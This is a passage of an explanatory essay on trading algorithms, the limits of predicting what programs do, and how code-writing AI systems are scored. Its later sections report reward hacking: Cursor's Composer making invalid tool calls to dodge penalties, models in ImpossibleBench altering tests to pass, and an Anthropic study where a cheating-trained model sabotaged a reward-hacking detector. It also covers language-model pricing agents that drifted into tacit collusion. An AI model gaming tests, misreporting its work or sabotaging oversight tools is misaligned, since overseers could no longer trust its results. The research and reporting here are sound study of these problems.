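The European Union's rules under the MiFID II directive, which have applied since January 2018, set more detailed technical requirements. Firms must test trading algorithms separately from production, then limit the number and value of orders when they first deploy them. They must have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also count how often a strategy repeats itself and switch it off automatically after a set number of repetitions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. A low enough limit would have stopped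 Power Peg within moments. Under the EU's separate market abuse rules, orders can count as manipulation because they disrupt trading or give a misleading picture of supply and demand.

US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel, which is difficult to prove from orders alone because honest traders also cancel orders often. Intent is even harder to prove against a programmer who placed no orders. Jitesh Thakkar ran a software company near Chicago, Edge Financial Technologies, which wrote a custom trading tool for Sarao. One of its functions kept his orders at the back of the queue at their price. Whenever another trader's order joined the queue behind his, the tool slightly changed the size of his order, which made the exchange treat it as the newest. An order at the back is the least likely to trade, which is useful to a trader who wants others to see the order but not fill it.

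Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing, but not with spoofing itself. Sarao, who had pleaded guilty in 2016, testified for the prosecution at the trial in Chicago in 2019. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy for lack of evidence that the two men had agreed to commit a crime. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other charges, and the government dropped them later that month. Thakkar's company settled the CFTC's separate civil case in 2020.

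The case therefore produced no ruling on when writing a tool becomes a crime, or on how suspicious a function has to look before a programmer ought to ask what it is for. The prosecution argued that the function made sense only for spoofing, so Thakkar must have known its purpose. The defence replied that he had built what a client ordered. The program's text was the same on either account. The charge of aiding and abetting depended on what Thakkar knew and intended, and the jurors could not agree about that.

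### Programs that learn to trade

Intent is even harder to find when nobody wrote the strategy. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several programs have private information about an asset's value. Each program uses reinforcement learning, trying different order sizes and coming to favour those that have earned more. The programs cannot communicate and have no instructions to cooperate.

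When informed traders compete, they trade heavily on what they know until their profits are small. The programs traded less heavily and earned more than they would have under competition. In some of the simulated markets, they had learned to trade heavily after a price movement that suggested another program had done so, which made it more profitable for all of them to limit their trading. In others, they traded less because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck tended to stop placing large orders permanently, and because all the programs learned the same way, they all ended up trading less.

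To establish collusion, US antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and these programs made none. A reviewer reading the learning code would find only a routine for increasing one trader's profit. However, the experiment used a simplified market with few informed traders, and the programs learned by a simple method over very long runs. Repeating the simulation makes its averages more precise, but it doesn't make the simulation more like a real exchange, where new firms can enter and compete the extra profit away.

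Language models can show a similar pattern when they set prices for goods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised in 2025), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and seemingly minor changes to the instructions affected how far above it they settled. The experiment used simulated customers and only two sellers, and the model is now several generations old.

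In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures for a little over two weeks. All six received the same instructions and market data. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model gained about 5 percent. The other four, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, lost roughly 30 to 63 percent.

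The losses were real, but the ranking is weak evidence of skill. Each model had one account, over one short period in one volatile market, and trading with borrowed money magnified the effects of luck. One of the six would have finished first even if none had any skill. The contest did test the models with live fees and prices that were not known in advance, which a backtest cannot do. But accounts of $10,000 are too small to move a large market noticeably, so the results don't show what would happen to prices if a model managed billions of dollars, or if thousands of accounts followed the same model.

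## Predicting what a program will do before it runs

People use backtests, code reviews and Terraform plans to predict what a program will do. An AI can choose programs for their effects only if it can predict those effects, at least roughly. There is an absolute mathematical limit on such predictions, but engineers usually run into practical limits first.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given *semantic* property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Semantic properties depend on what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever outputs a negative number. The theorem does not cover *syntactic* properties, which depend only on the program's text. For example, anyone can check whether the word `delete` appears by searching for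 it.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Now suppose somebody invents a checker that always determines correctly whether a program will delete the file `records.db`. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, an engineer could write a new program Q with two steps:

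1. Run P on x in a simulator, where P cannot touch any real files.
2. Delete `records.db`.

Q reaches step 2 and deletes the file only if P stops. The checker's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, and the engineer could use this method for any P and x. Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether P stops for every P and x, so the checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a *reduction*. The same argument would apply if step 2 sent a payment or sold shares.

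The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a script that only prints one line and then stops deletes nothing. People can also answer questions about a limited number of steps. An engineer can find out whether a program deletes the file within its first million steps on a given input by running it in a sandbox for that many steps.

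A checker can also be *conservative*, meaning it may reject safe programs but never passes an unsafe one. For example, it might reject every program that contains a command capable of deleting a file. No program that deletes the file would pass, but the checker would also reject Q when P never stops and the file is safe. Developers of such tools have to decide how many false alarms their users will accept.

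### What the text leaves out

A program's text may lack facts that determine its effects, even when the program is short and certain to finish. Some of these facts don't exist yet. For instance, when Terraform plans a new server, AWS has not yet assigned the server's address, so the plan marks the address as "known after apply".

Other facts change between the moment a program checks them and the moment it acts. Suppose a payment program confirms that an account holds £500 and then pays out £500. If another program withdraws £300 in the few milliseconds between the check and the payment, the account ends up overdrawn, although both programs checked the balance first. The DynamoDB outage began with a gap of this kind. The bank can close the gap by checking and paying in one indivisible step, but a reviewer who reads only one of the programs may not notice it.

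Test environments lack production's data and load, so a migration that runs quickly on a test copy may still block the live table. Copying all of a company's data into the test environment would expose private records to more people and still wouldn't reproduce customer activity. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Each change goes through automated tests, review and a limited first release, but a small fraction still cause severe incidents through subtle interactions, incomplete checks or wrong settings.

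People also react to programs. A backtest leaves out the effect of a firm's own orders on the price, and the same problem arises outside markets. Suppose a company starts running a nightly script that deletes shared files nobody has modified for 90 days. An engineer can list which files it will delete on the first night. But once staff learn about the rule, some will change a character in their old files every few months to keep them. The number of files the script deletes six months later depends on how many people do this, which the engineer can't learn from the code or the disk.

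### Smith on proof and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack because its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. Officers judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody retaliated. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, argued that a mathematical proof that the system's software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

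To prove a program correct, a programmer needs a *specification*, a formal description of what the program should achieve. The proof shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. But the program and the specification both rely on the same simplified model of the world. If that model leaves out the moon, a missile-warning system can be proved correct and still raise a false alarm when the moon rises. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He added that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

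In his one-line example of a faulty specification, a program is given a number C and must find two numbers A and B that multiply to give C. A programmer proves that her program satisfies the specification, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. She adds a rule that neither answer may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the new specification.

Simulation has the same weakness, because programmers build a simulator from their model. A simulation tests whether the program suits the model, but only real-world use tests the model itself. Human behaviour is especially hard to specify. Smith observed that designers often avoid the difficulty by describing what the machine does internally, such as raising the voltage on a line. They can prove things about that, but people care whether the system launches a missile only when an attack is real.

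Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had claimed that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Smith's argument is a good reply if "consequences" includes what happens outside the computer. But Smith allowed that models work better in orderly domains such as warehouse stock, and that attempting a proof uncovers many errors because it forces programmers to spell out their assumptions. His estimate that proofs could handle only a few hundred lines of code is long out of date, but larger proofs still depend on a model. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The wrong assumption behind CrowdStrike's validator is a recent example of a faulty model.

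### Making effects visible in advance

Engineers can reduce the amount they have to predict. A dry run lists the changes a program would make, given the conditions it finds at the time. Restricted permissions limit what the program can do, whatever its code contains. If the account that runs a deletion script can write only to `/var/tmp/stuff`, the script can't delete anything elsewhere. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the operating system only allows or refuses each request and doesn't analyse the program. But the script can still delete every file in that folder. A program with narrow permissions may also pass instructions to one with wider permissions, as an engineer does when she merges code that a pipeline installs.

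Some programming languages mark side effects in the code. In most languages, a reader who comes across `total(invoices)` cannot tell from that line whether it adds up the invoices or also pays them. Haskell, which a committee of researchers first defined in 1990, records the difference in each function's *type*, a description of what the function takes and returns:

```
selectOld  :: Day -> [(FilePath, Day)] -> [FilePath]
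removeFile :: FilePath -> IO ()
```

In Haskell, the function `selectOld` takes today's date and a list of files with their dates, and returns a list of files. Its type does not include `IO` (input and output), so it cannot delete a file. It can't read the computer's clock either, so the programmer has to supply the date. The function `removeFile` takes a file's name and returns a value of type `IO ()`, which describes an action. A program could create a thousand such values and discard half of them without deleting any files. Deletion happens only when the *runtime*, the software that executes the finished program, performs an action called `main` and the actions that `main` includes.

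A Haskell program is a value that describes actions, and the runtime performs them. The compiler's type checker rejects code that performs an action inside a function whose type rules actions out. Unlike a test, this check covers every possible input. It is compatible with Rice's theorem because it is conservative, so a function marked `IO` might never change anything.

The types reveal little about the actions. Printing a greeting and erasing a disk can both have the type `IO ()`. Programmers can define narrower types that permit only certain actions, such as reading files, but a type that permits deleting files doesn't show whether anyone needs the file being deleted. Haskell also has a function, `unsafePerformIO`, that hides an action behind an ordinary type, although a stricter mode of the language forbids it. A Haskell function that returns the text of GNU's `find` command has no side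 effects, because the text is an ordinary string, but if another program runs that string, Haskell's types don't limit what happens.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Which changes the tool would request, given what it read | Later changes in what it read, and the consequences of the requests |
| Restricted permissions | No direct effects outside the permitted set | Damage inside the set, and effects through other programs |
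| Haskell's types | No side effects in functions without `IO`, unless code uses the unsafe function | What an `IO` action does, and what others do with returned text |
| Proof | The program satisfies its specification | Whether the specification matches the intention and the model matches the world |

### How well AI models predict a program's results

Researchers usually test how well an AI model can predict what code will do by giving it a program and an input and asking for the output, without letting it run anything. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) did this with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4, the best model at the time, correctly predicted 81 percent of the outputs when it reasoned step by step. When asked instead for an input that would produce a given output, it succeeded 75 percent of the time.

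The next year, Meta trained a model specifically to predict execution. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWM* that models normally learn code as if it were any other text, from left to right and top to bottom. Their Code World Model also learned from *execution traces*, records of the values of a program's variables after each line. They collected traces of more than 120 million functions. The model correctly predicted 94.3 percent of CRUXEval's outputs.

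The traces left out global variables, which the whole program shares, and "external side effects". A trace of a function that deletes a file would therefore show the function's variables but not the deletion. Some side effects did appear in another part of the training data, 3 million recorded sessions in which AI agents edited code and ran commands in isolated containers. In a trial with smaller models, adding the traces raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. The share of real software problems the model could fix barely changed, from 18.6 to 18.4 percent, but rose to 22.1 percent when Meta added the recorded sessions.

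Copet and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise programs that never stop. On 230 small programs, half of which stopped, the Code World Model was right about 94 percent of the time, as was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Turing's proof allows for this, since it rules out only a procedure that never fails. The researchers advise caution because the programs were short and self-contained, and because real software has hundreds or thousands of loops that end for each one that doesn't. If a model were 94 percent accurate on both kinds of loop and one loop in 1,000 never ended, the model would raise about 60 false alarms for every endless loop it correctly flagged.

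Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, set harder tasks. They took 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, and gave each a short and a long run. One reads a string of zeros and ones, and goes round its main loop 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long one. The researchers also asked for the values of certain variables partway through the long run and just after the loop. The strongest of the four models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had these scores:

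| Task | With high reasoning | With minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output of the long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables during the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

After adjusting for the kind of task and the model, Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that small mistakes accumulate with each step in the Python programs. The longer inputs also differed in other ways, such as which branches of the program they used. The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and no other model got any right. One routine can't represent all library code, but this result shows that high scores on contest problems don't carry over to every program.

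To choose among its own programs, an AI has to predict what they will do, and earlier work had found models unreliable at this. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models both to solve contest problems and to predict outputs. It found that they could reliably predict the results of their own solutions, though they were somewhat less accurate than models trained on prediction alone.

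In ordinary work a coding agent can often run its program in a sandbox, so it has less need to predict the result. Prediction matters more when a run is slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

### From terminal output to live systems

Programs that train machine-learning models are slow to run. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model on records of about 497,000 such programs to predict what a program would print, including error messages and its reported score. On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, its predictions matched the real output 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for a much larger general model. Its accuracy dropped to 53.3 percent on three tasks it had not been trained on. It predicted every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because a program's speed depends on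 the size of the model it trains and of the data.

Ko and colleagues then gave these predictions to an AI agent. At each step the agent wrote four candidate programs, used the predicted results to select or combine them, and ran only the final one. This makes the agent a planner, like a chess program that searches ahead. Its average position in the competitions rose from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and the 52nd, depending on the method of selection. For four of the five methods, the gain was less than twice its standard error, so the benefit is uncertain. Still, the agent could plan with forecasts that were wrong about a fifth of the time. It compared scores in an isolated competition and had no effect on anyone's live system.

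A model that simulates a whole computer also has to predict side effects. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how terminals, phones and other environments would respond to an agent's actions. The team reports that these models outperform the leading general models on a benchmark it built from real sessions. The benchmark's instructions for terminals, which *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) reproduces in part, require the model to keep track of files that earlier commands created, changed or deleted. If a command deletes a file and a later one tries to read it, the model should predict an error. But the model only has to output what would appear on the screen, so a mistake about a deleted file may go unnoticed until a later command depends on that file.

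A model can also write a simulator as ordinary code instead of predicting each response itself. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can then inspect the simulator and replay its results exactly. Smith's objection still applies, because the simulator contains only what its author thought to include.

Predicting effects in production is harder, and researchers have measured it only in a limited form. Meta has not evaluated the Code World Model in production, but *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a simpler system the company uses to estimate how likely a code change is to cause a severe fault for users. The system learned from past changes that had caused such faults. Holding back the 5 percent of changes it rated riskiest would have caught 18.7 percent of the faults, nearly four times as many as holding back the same number at random. Catching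 84.6 percent would have required holding back half of all changes. At the 5 percent level, language models trained for the task caught about 1.4 times as many faults as the simpler system.

Amazon's Prime Video has tried a similar method as an alternative to freezing all changes at risky times. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, reports that the best version detected 83 percent of risky changes, averaged over Prime Video's data and a public collection. The complexity of the changed code predicted risk much better than the number of lines did.

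These systems estimate the chance that something will go wrong. They do not predict which records a change will delete, which customers it will lock out or how much it will cost, and none of the tests of execution prediction checked such forecasts against a live system. The risk scores also depend on faults that somebody noticed and traced to a particular change, so GitLab's failing backup job would have counted as harmless until somebody noticed the failure.

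## What AI systems that write code are scored on

Meta and Prime Video trained their risk-rating systems on faults that had occurred in production. Developers score most AI systems that write code on results much closer to the code itself, such as whether a program passes a set of tests.

Developers use these scores in two ways. In *training*, they adjust the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *selection*, they leave the model unchanged and keep the highest-scoring of several programs it has written. Both methods make whatever raises the score more common, including things nobody meant to encourage.

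The scores differ in how far they reach into the world, as the script that deletes files more than 90 days old can show:

| Kind of score | What it would measure | A bad script that could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human code | Overlap with an expert's version of the line | One with `+9` in place of `+90` |
| A reviewer's opinion | Whether a reader approves of the line | One with a fault the reader overlooks |
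| Tests in a sandbox | Whether the right files disappear from a test folder | One that works only on the test folder |
| Successful deployment | Whether the script installs and starts on a real server | One that starts normally and clears the wrong folder |
| Results in live use | Free disk space and complaints over the next month | One that deletes files nobody will need until next year |

### Resemblance to human code

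A language model first learns to imitate existing text, including a great deal of code, by predicting each next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Training raises the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text, which doesn't require running any of the code.

Researchers also grade finished programs by their resemblance to a reference version. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that the two programs share. CodeBERTScore compares them using a language model's internal representation of each. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores alongside the results of checks on the code.

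Similarity to a correct program is a poor guide to what code does when it runs. The dangerous `+9` version of the deletion command contains 37 of the original's 38 characters, while a correct version in another programming language might share almost none of them. Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) note in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* that similarity measures can give code high scores without confirming that it works.

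Training a model to imitate people's code rewards it for reproducing their usual habits. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, found two likely examples when they had six models write configurations for AWS. The models often used a function for filling in variables where there were no variables, probably because so many public examples do the same. They also left settings blank for the user to complete, another common pattern in public code. AWS rejects configurations with missing values, and these blanks were the most frequent error, at 14.7 percent of the total.

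### A reviewer's opinion

Reinforcement learning, which the simulated trading programs used, scores each output a model tries with a number called a *reward*. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, a 2025 paper, describes two versions that rely on opinions. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements shape the reward. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. The other version replaces the people with AI models or fixed rules, which cost less.

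How well a reviewer's rating reflects what a script will do depends on what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who works out that `+9` will delete almost three months of files will mark the script down, but a check of only spelling and layout will miss the problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scripts contain a serious fault and the reviewers notice 80 of them. Training on their ratings discourages faults like those 80, but rewards the other 20 faulty scripts as if they were sound. The model therefore learns to write code that looks right to its reviewers, which doesn't always work.

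Developers can combine opinions with tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for code, describes a method that gives a model credit for good reasoning only if its program also runs correctly.

### Reinforcement learning from test results

Running a program gives trainers evidence that no reader can supply. A common way to train on it works like this:

1. The trainers choose a task, such as writing the deletion script, and prepare tests. One test might fill a folder with files of known ages, run the script and check which files are left.
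2. The model writes several programs for the task, say eight. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the programs differ.
3. A sandbox runs each program against the tests. A program that passes them all earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each program's own. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25.
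5. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the two successful programs more likely and the six failures less likely.
6. The adjusted model writes new programs, and the cycle repeats.

The adjustment in step 5 follows from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, and π is the probability that the model writes program *a* when given task *s*. *R* is the reward for that program, and *J* is the reward the model would get on average. The left side is the direction of parameter change that raises *J* fastest. The right side is an average that the trainers can estimate from programs the model has already written. Subtracting the group's average in step 4 mainly makes that estimate less noisy.

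A model trained on results can improve by trial and error, without predicting anything, because training strengthens whatever produced the programs that passed. But a model that can predict which programs will pass should score better, so this training may also encourage prediction.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that reinforcement learning suits programming because a computer is easier to simulate accurately than the physical world a robot works in. The person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate.

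*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* says that where tests exist, running the code is the most faithful source of reward for writing programs from descriptions, but warns that this reward is often sparse. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time and writes programs in groups of eight, all eight will fail in about 92 percent of groups. Each program's reward then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

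Trainers can give partial credit instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent, as it works, for reducing the errors a compiler or type checker finds. Each state of the code gets a value, Φ, which falls with every error and rises with measures of safety and of confidence that the agent is working on the right piece of code. The agent's reward for each step depends on how much Φ changes.

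In its simplest form, scoring the change in the number of errors prevents an agent from gaining points by introducing errors and then fixing them. If each error counts for one point, an agent that goes from five errors to two gains three points. An agent that introduces three errors and then fixes them gains nothing overall, because it loses three points and then earns them back. An empty file may also have no errors, so the paper adds this reward to the one for finishing the task instead of replacing it.

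Test results are already small-scale outcomes, because running the deletion script deletes real files from the sandbox's disposable disk. Training favours programs that have the effects the tests check for, and it ignores all other effects. For example, a script that deletes every file passes if the tests check only that the old files are gone.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centres

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses measured results to select programs. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an *evaluator*, which is code that scores other code. Language models then propose changes to the program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system compiles and scores each new program, then returns only the top-ranked correct ones to a database as starting points for further changes. The system also preserves some variety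 in features such as length and complexity, so a program can be kept without being the best overall.

Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule targets "stranded resources". If a machine's jobs use all of its memory but only a quarter of its processors, for example, the remaining processors sit idle because no other job fits. Choosing a better mix of jobs for each machine leaves less capacity idle.

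AlphaEvolve selected the rule by its measured performance before Google put it into use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The figure is the company's own and describes a success it chose to publish, but it comes from live operation rather than a backtest.

The language models in AlphaEvolve did not need to predict that a particular rule would free processors, because they proposed text and the evaluator kept what worked. AlphaEvolve as a whole still selected a program for its expected effect on Google's machines. Effects that the evaluator did not measure would not have influenced the selection. If a rule saved capacity by making some jobs wait longer, it would have lost points for this only if the evaluator counted waiting times.

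### Infrastructure that has to deploy

A configuration can be valid text and still fail when a cloud provider tries to build what it describes. Researchers have therefore written benchmarks for infrastructure code, though most don't build anything. The early benchmark IaC-Eval (2024) asked models to write Terraform configurations from descriptions. GPT-4 solved 19.36 percent of the tasks, compared with 86.6 percent on a set of ordinary Python problems. Khan and colleagues later reported that GPT-5 scored 54.9 percent on IaC-Eval when it could look up related material, and 74.0 percent when several agents based on it planned, wrote and checked the configuration together. Without feedback from trial deployments, the agents' score dropped to 56.9 percent.

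Jouini tested newer models on 186 updated tasks from IaC-Eval, checking whether each configuration was valid, produced a working plan and complied with written policies. On the first attempt, GPT-4o passed 41.4 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 62.4 percent. GPT-4o's pass rate rose to 70.4 percent with access to documentation, and to 84.4 percent when it was also given the errors and allowed up to three retries.

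Some of the policies were unfair because they required an object to have a particular name, such as "example", that the task never mentioned. After the retries, 14 of GPT-4o's configurations still failed at the policy stage, and 11 of those passed once Jouini showed the model the policy. A low score on a task with unstated requirements reflects missing information more than a lack of skill, and training on it would reward a model for guessing those requirements.

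In most companies, engineers spend more time changing existing infrastructure than describing it from scratch. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 edits to existing projects that use an AWS toolkit and have about 10 files on average. The researchers ran unit tests on the resulting configuration but did not deploy it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest first-attempt score, 34 percent, and reached 64 percent after one round of detailed feedback. An older Claude model reached 65 percent with both feedback and documentation. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

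The feedback may also have made the second attempts too easy. An engineer working on a new system has no answer to copy, but Tarasova and colleagues point out that the error messages often contained the exact values the tests expected, so a model could copy them without understanding the problem.

Zhang and colleagues went furthest by deploying each configuration in an AWS test account and then removing everything it had created. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks involving 58 AWS services. On the first attempt, the six models succeeded on 20.8 to 30.2 percent of the tasks. Of the configurations that passed a syntax check, 42.7 percent failed to deploy.

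The models then received error messages and tried again. After up to 15 attempts, the weakest model had succeeded on 55.2 percent of the tasks and the strongest, Claude 3.5, on 95.5 percent. With specific advice from a cloud engineer and up to 25 attempts, all six models passed 90 percent. The engineer could consult a working solution to each task while writing the advice, so part of that last improvement came from the engineer.

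| Benchmark | How it judges success | Best first attempt without extra help | Best result with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jouini, 186 tasks | Valid, plans successfully and satisfies policies | 62.4% | 84.4% |
| Tarasova and colleagues, 100 edits | Passes unit tests | 34% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 153 tasks | Deploys in a test account | 30.2% | 98.0%, including an engineer's advice |

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because the tasks and models differ.

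Repeated feedback did much less to make the configurations match what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert to list the required objects and settings for a random sample of 51 tasks, then checked the models' final configurations against the lists. On average, 58.8 percent contained all the required objects, 40.5 percent had all the required settings, and 25.2 percent had both. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the requests were often ambiguous and some of the listed settings may have been as hard to guess as Jouini's hidden names.

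Security results were worse. Configurations that deployed successfully passed 75.3 percent of the individual security checks, but only 8.4 percent of the deployed configurations with relevant checks passed all of them. The two figures are compatible, since a configuration with a 75.3 percent chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass all nine about 8 percent of the time. One failed check can matter a great deal if it concerns, say, who may connect to a database.

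These results are unsurprising given the feedback the models received. AWS's error messages identified what prevented deployment, and AWS will deploy a database whether or not it is secure. Some models replaced missing values with arbitrary ones, which removes an error message even if the value is not what the user needs.

Grynets and colleagues found the same gap in three applications, each made up of several programs. They gave a model only the source code of each application and had it write the files needed to run it. All three ran, although one needed a newer version of a programming language. But the model consistently left out precautions that the developers had included in their own files, such as dividing the network so that a break-in at one program does not expose the rest. A test of whether the application runs would not have revealed these omissions. Three applications are a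 small sample, though, and the source code may not have indicated that anyone wanted those precautions.

### Training on live users

Cursor has trained two of its models on how customers respond to them. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

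0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the programmer has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Cursor did not tell the model how to estimate that chance. Jain presumes the model learned to represent it internally, but does not report a test of this. If the model did learn this, training on people's reactions led it to predict them.

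The policy gradient estimate works only with outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to customers to collect data for the next step. In 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

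In March 2026, Cursor described doing the same with Composer, which edits files and runs commands. Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it against standard tests and can release a new version about every five hours. When Jackson and colleagues compared versions, the new model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

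Live training also rewarded behaviour that Cursor did not want. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it had not written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but under this reward Composer would have kept editing less and less. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring and changed the reward.

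Both are examples of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are harder to fool than a simulated test because users are trying to get something done. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. Their own examples show how important that condition is.

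Feedback from live use captures more of the effects of code than sandbox tests do, but it can miss those that appear later. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. GitLab's broken backup job could have scored well on both of Cursor's measures, since the code stayed in place and nobody complained until the backups were needed.

### Passing the test without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models take such routes in programming tests. The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that adds two numbers, a test might expect 2 + 2 to give 5. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass indicates a shortcut, such as altering the test or adding a special case for its input. GPT-5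 passed about three-quarters of the tasks in one set based on real software projects.

The study is good evidence that models will often pass the tests by going against the instructions. The reason for a given pass is less clear, because a model might treat the tests as the better guide to what the user wants. The benchmark also does not show that the models had any aim beyond the task, since altering a test file is enough to explain the score.

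Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* examines whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests also behaves worse elsewhere. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to passing the tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12 percent of attempts.

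This is the strongest evidence of the three that a badly designed score can affect behaviour elsewhere. But the researchers had taught the model about the tricks and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It also doesn't show that the model was pursuing high scores everywhere. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. The spread of bad behaviour seems to have depended on how the model interpreted the cheating, not simply on the reward for it.

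Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

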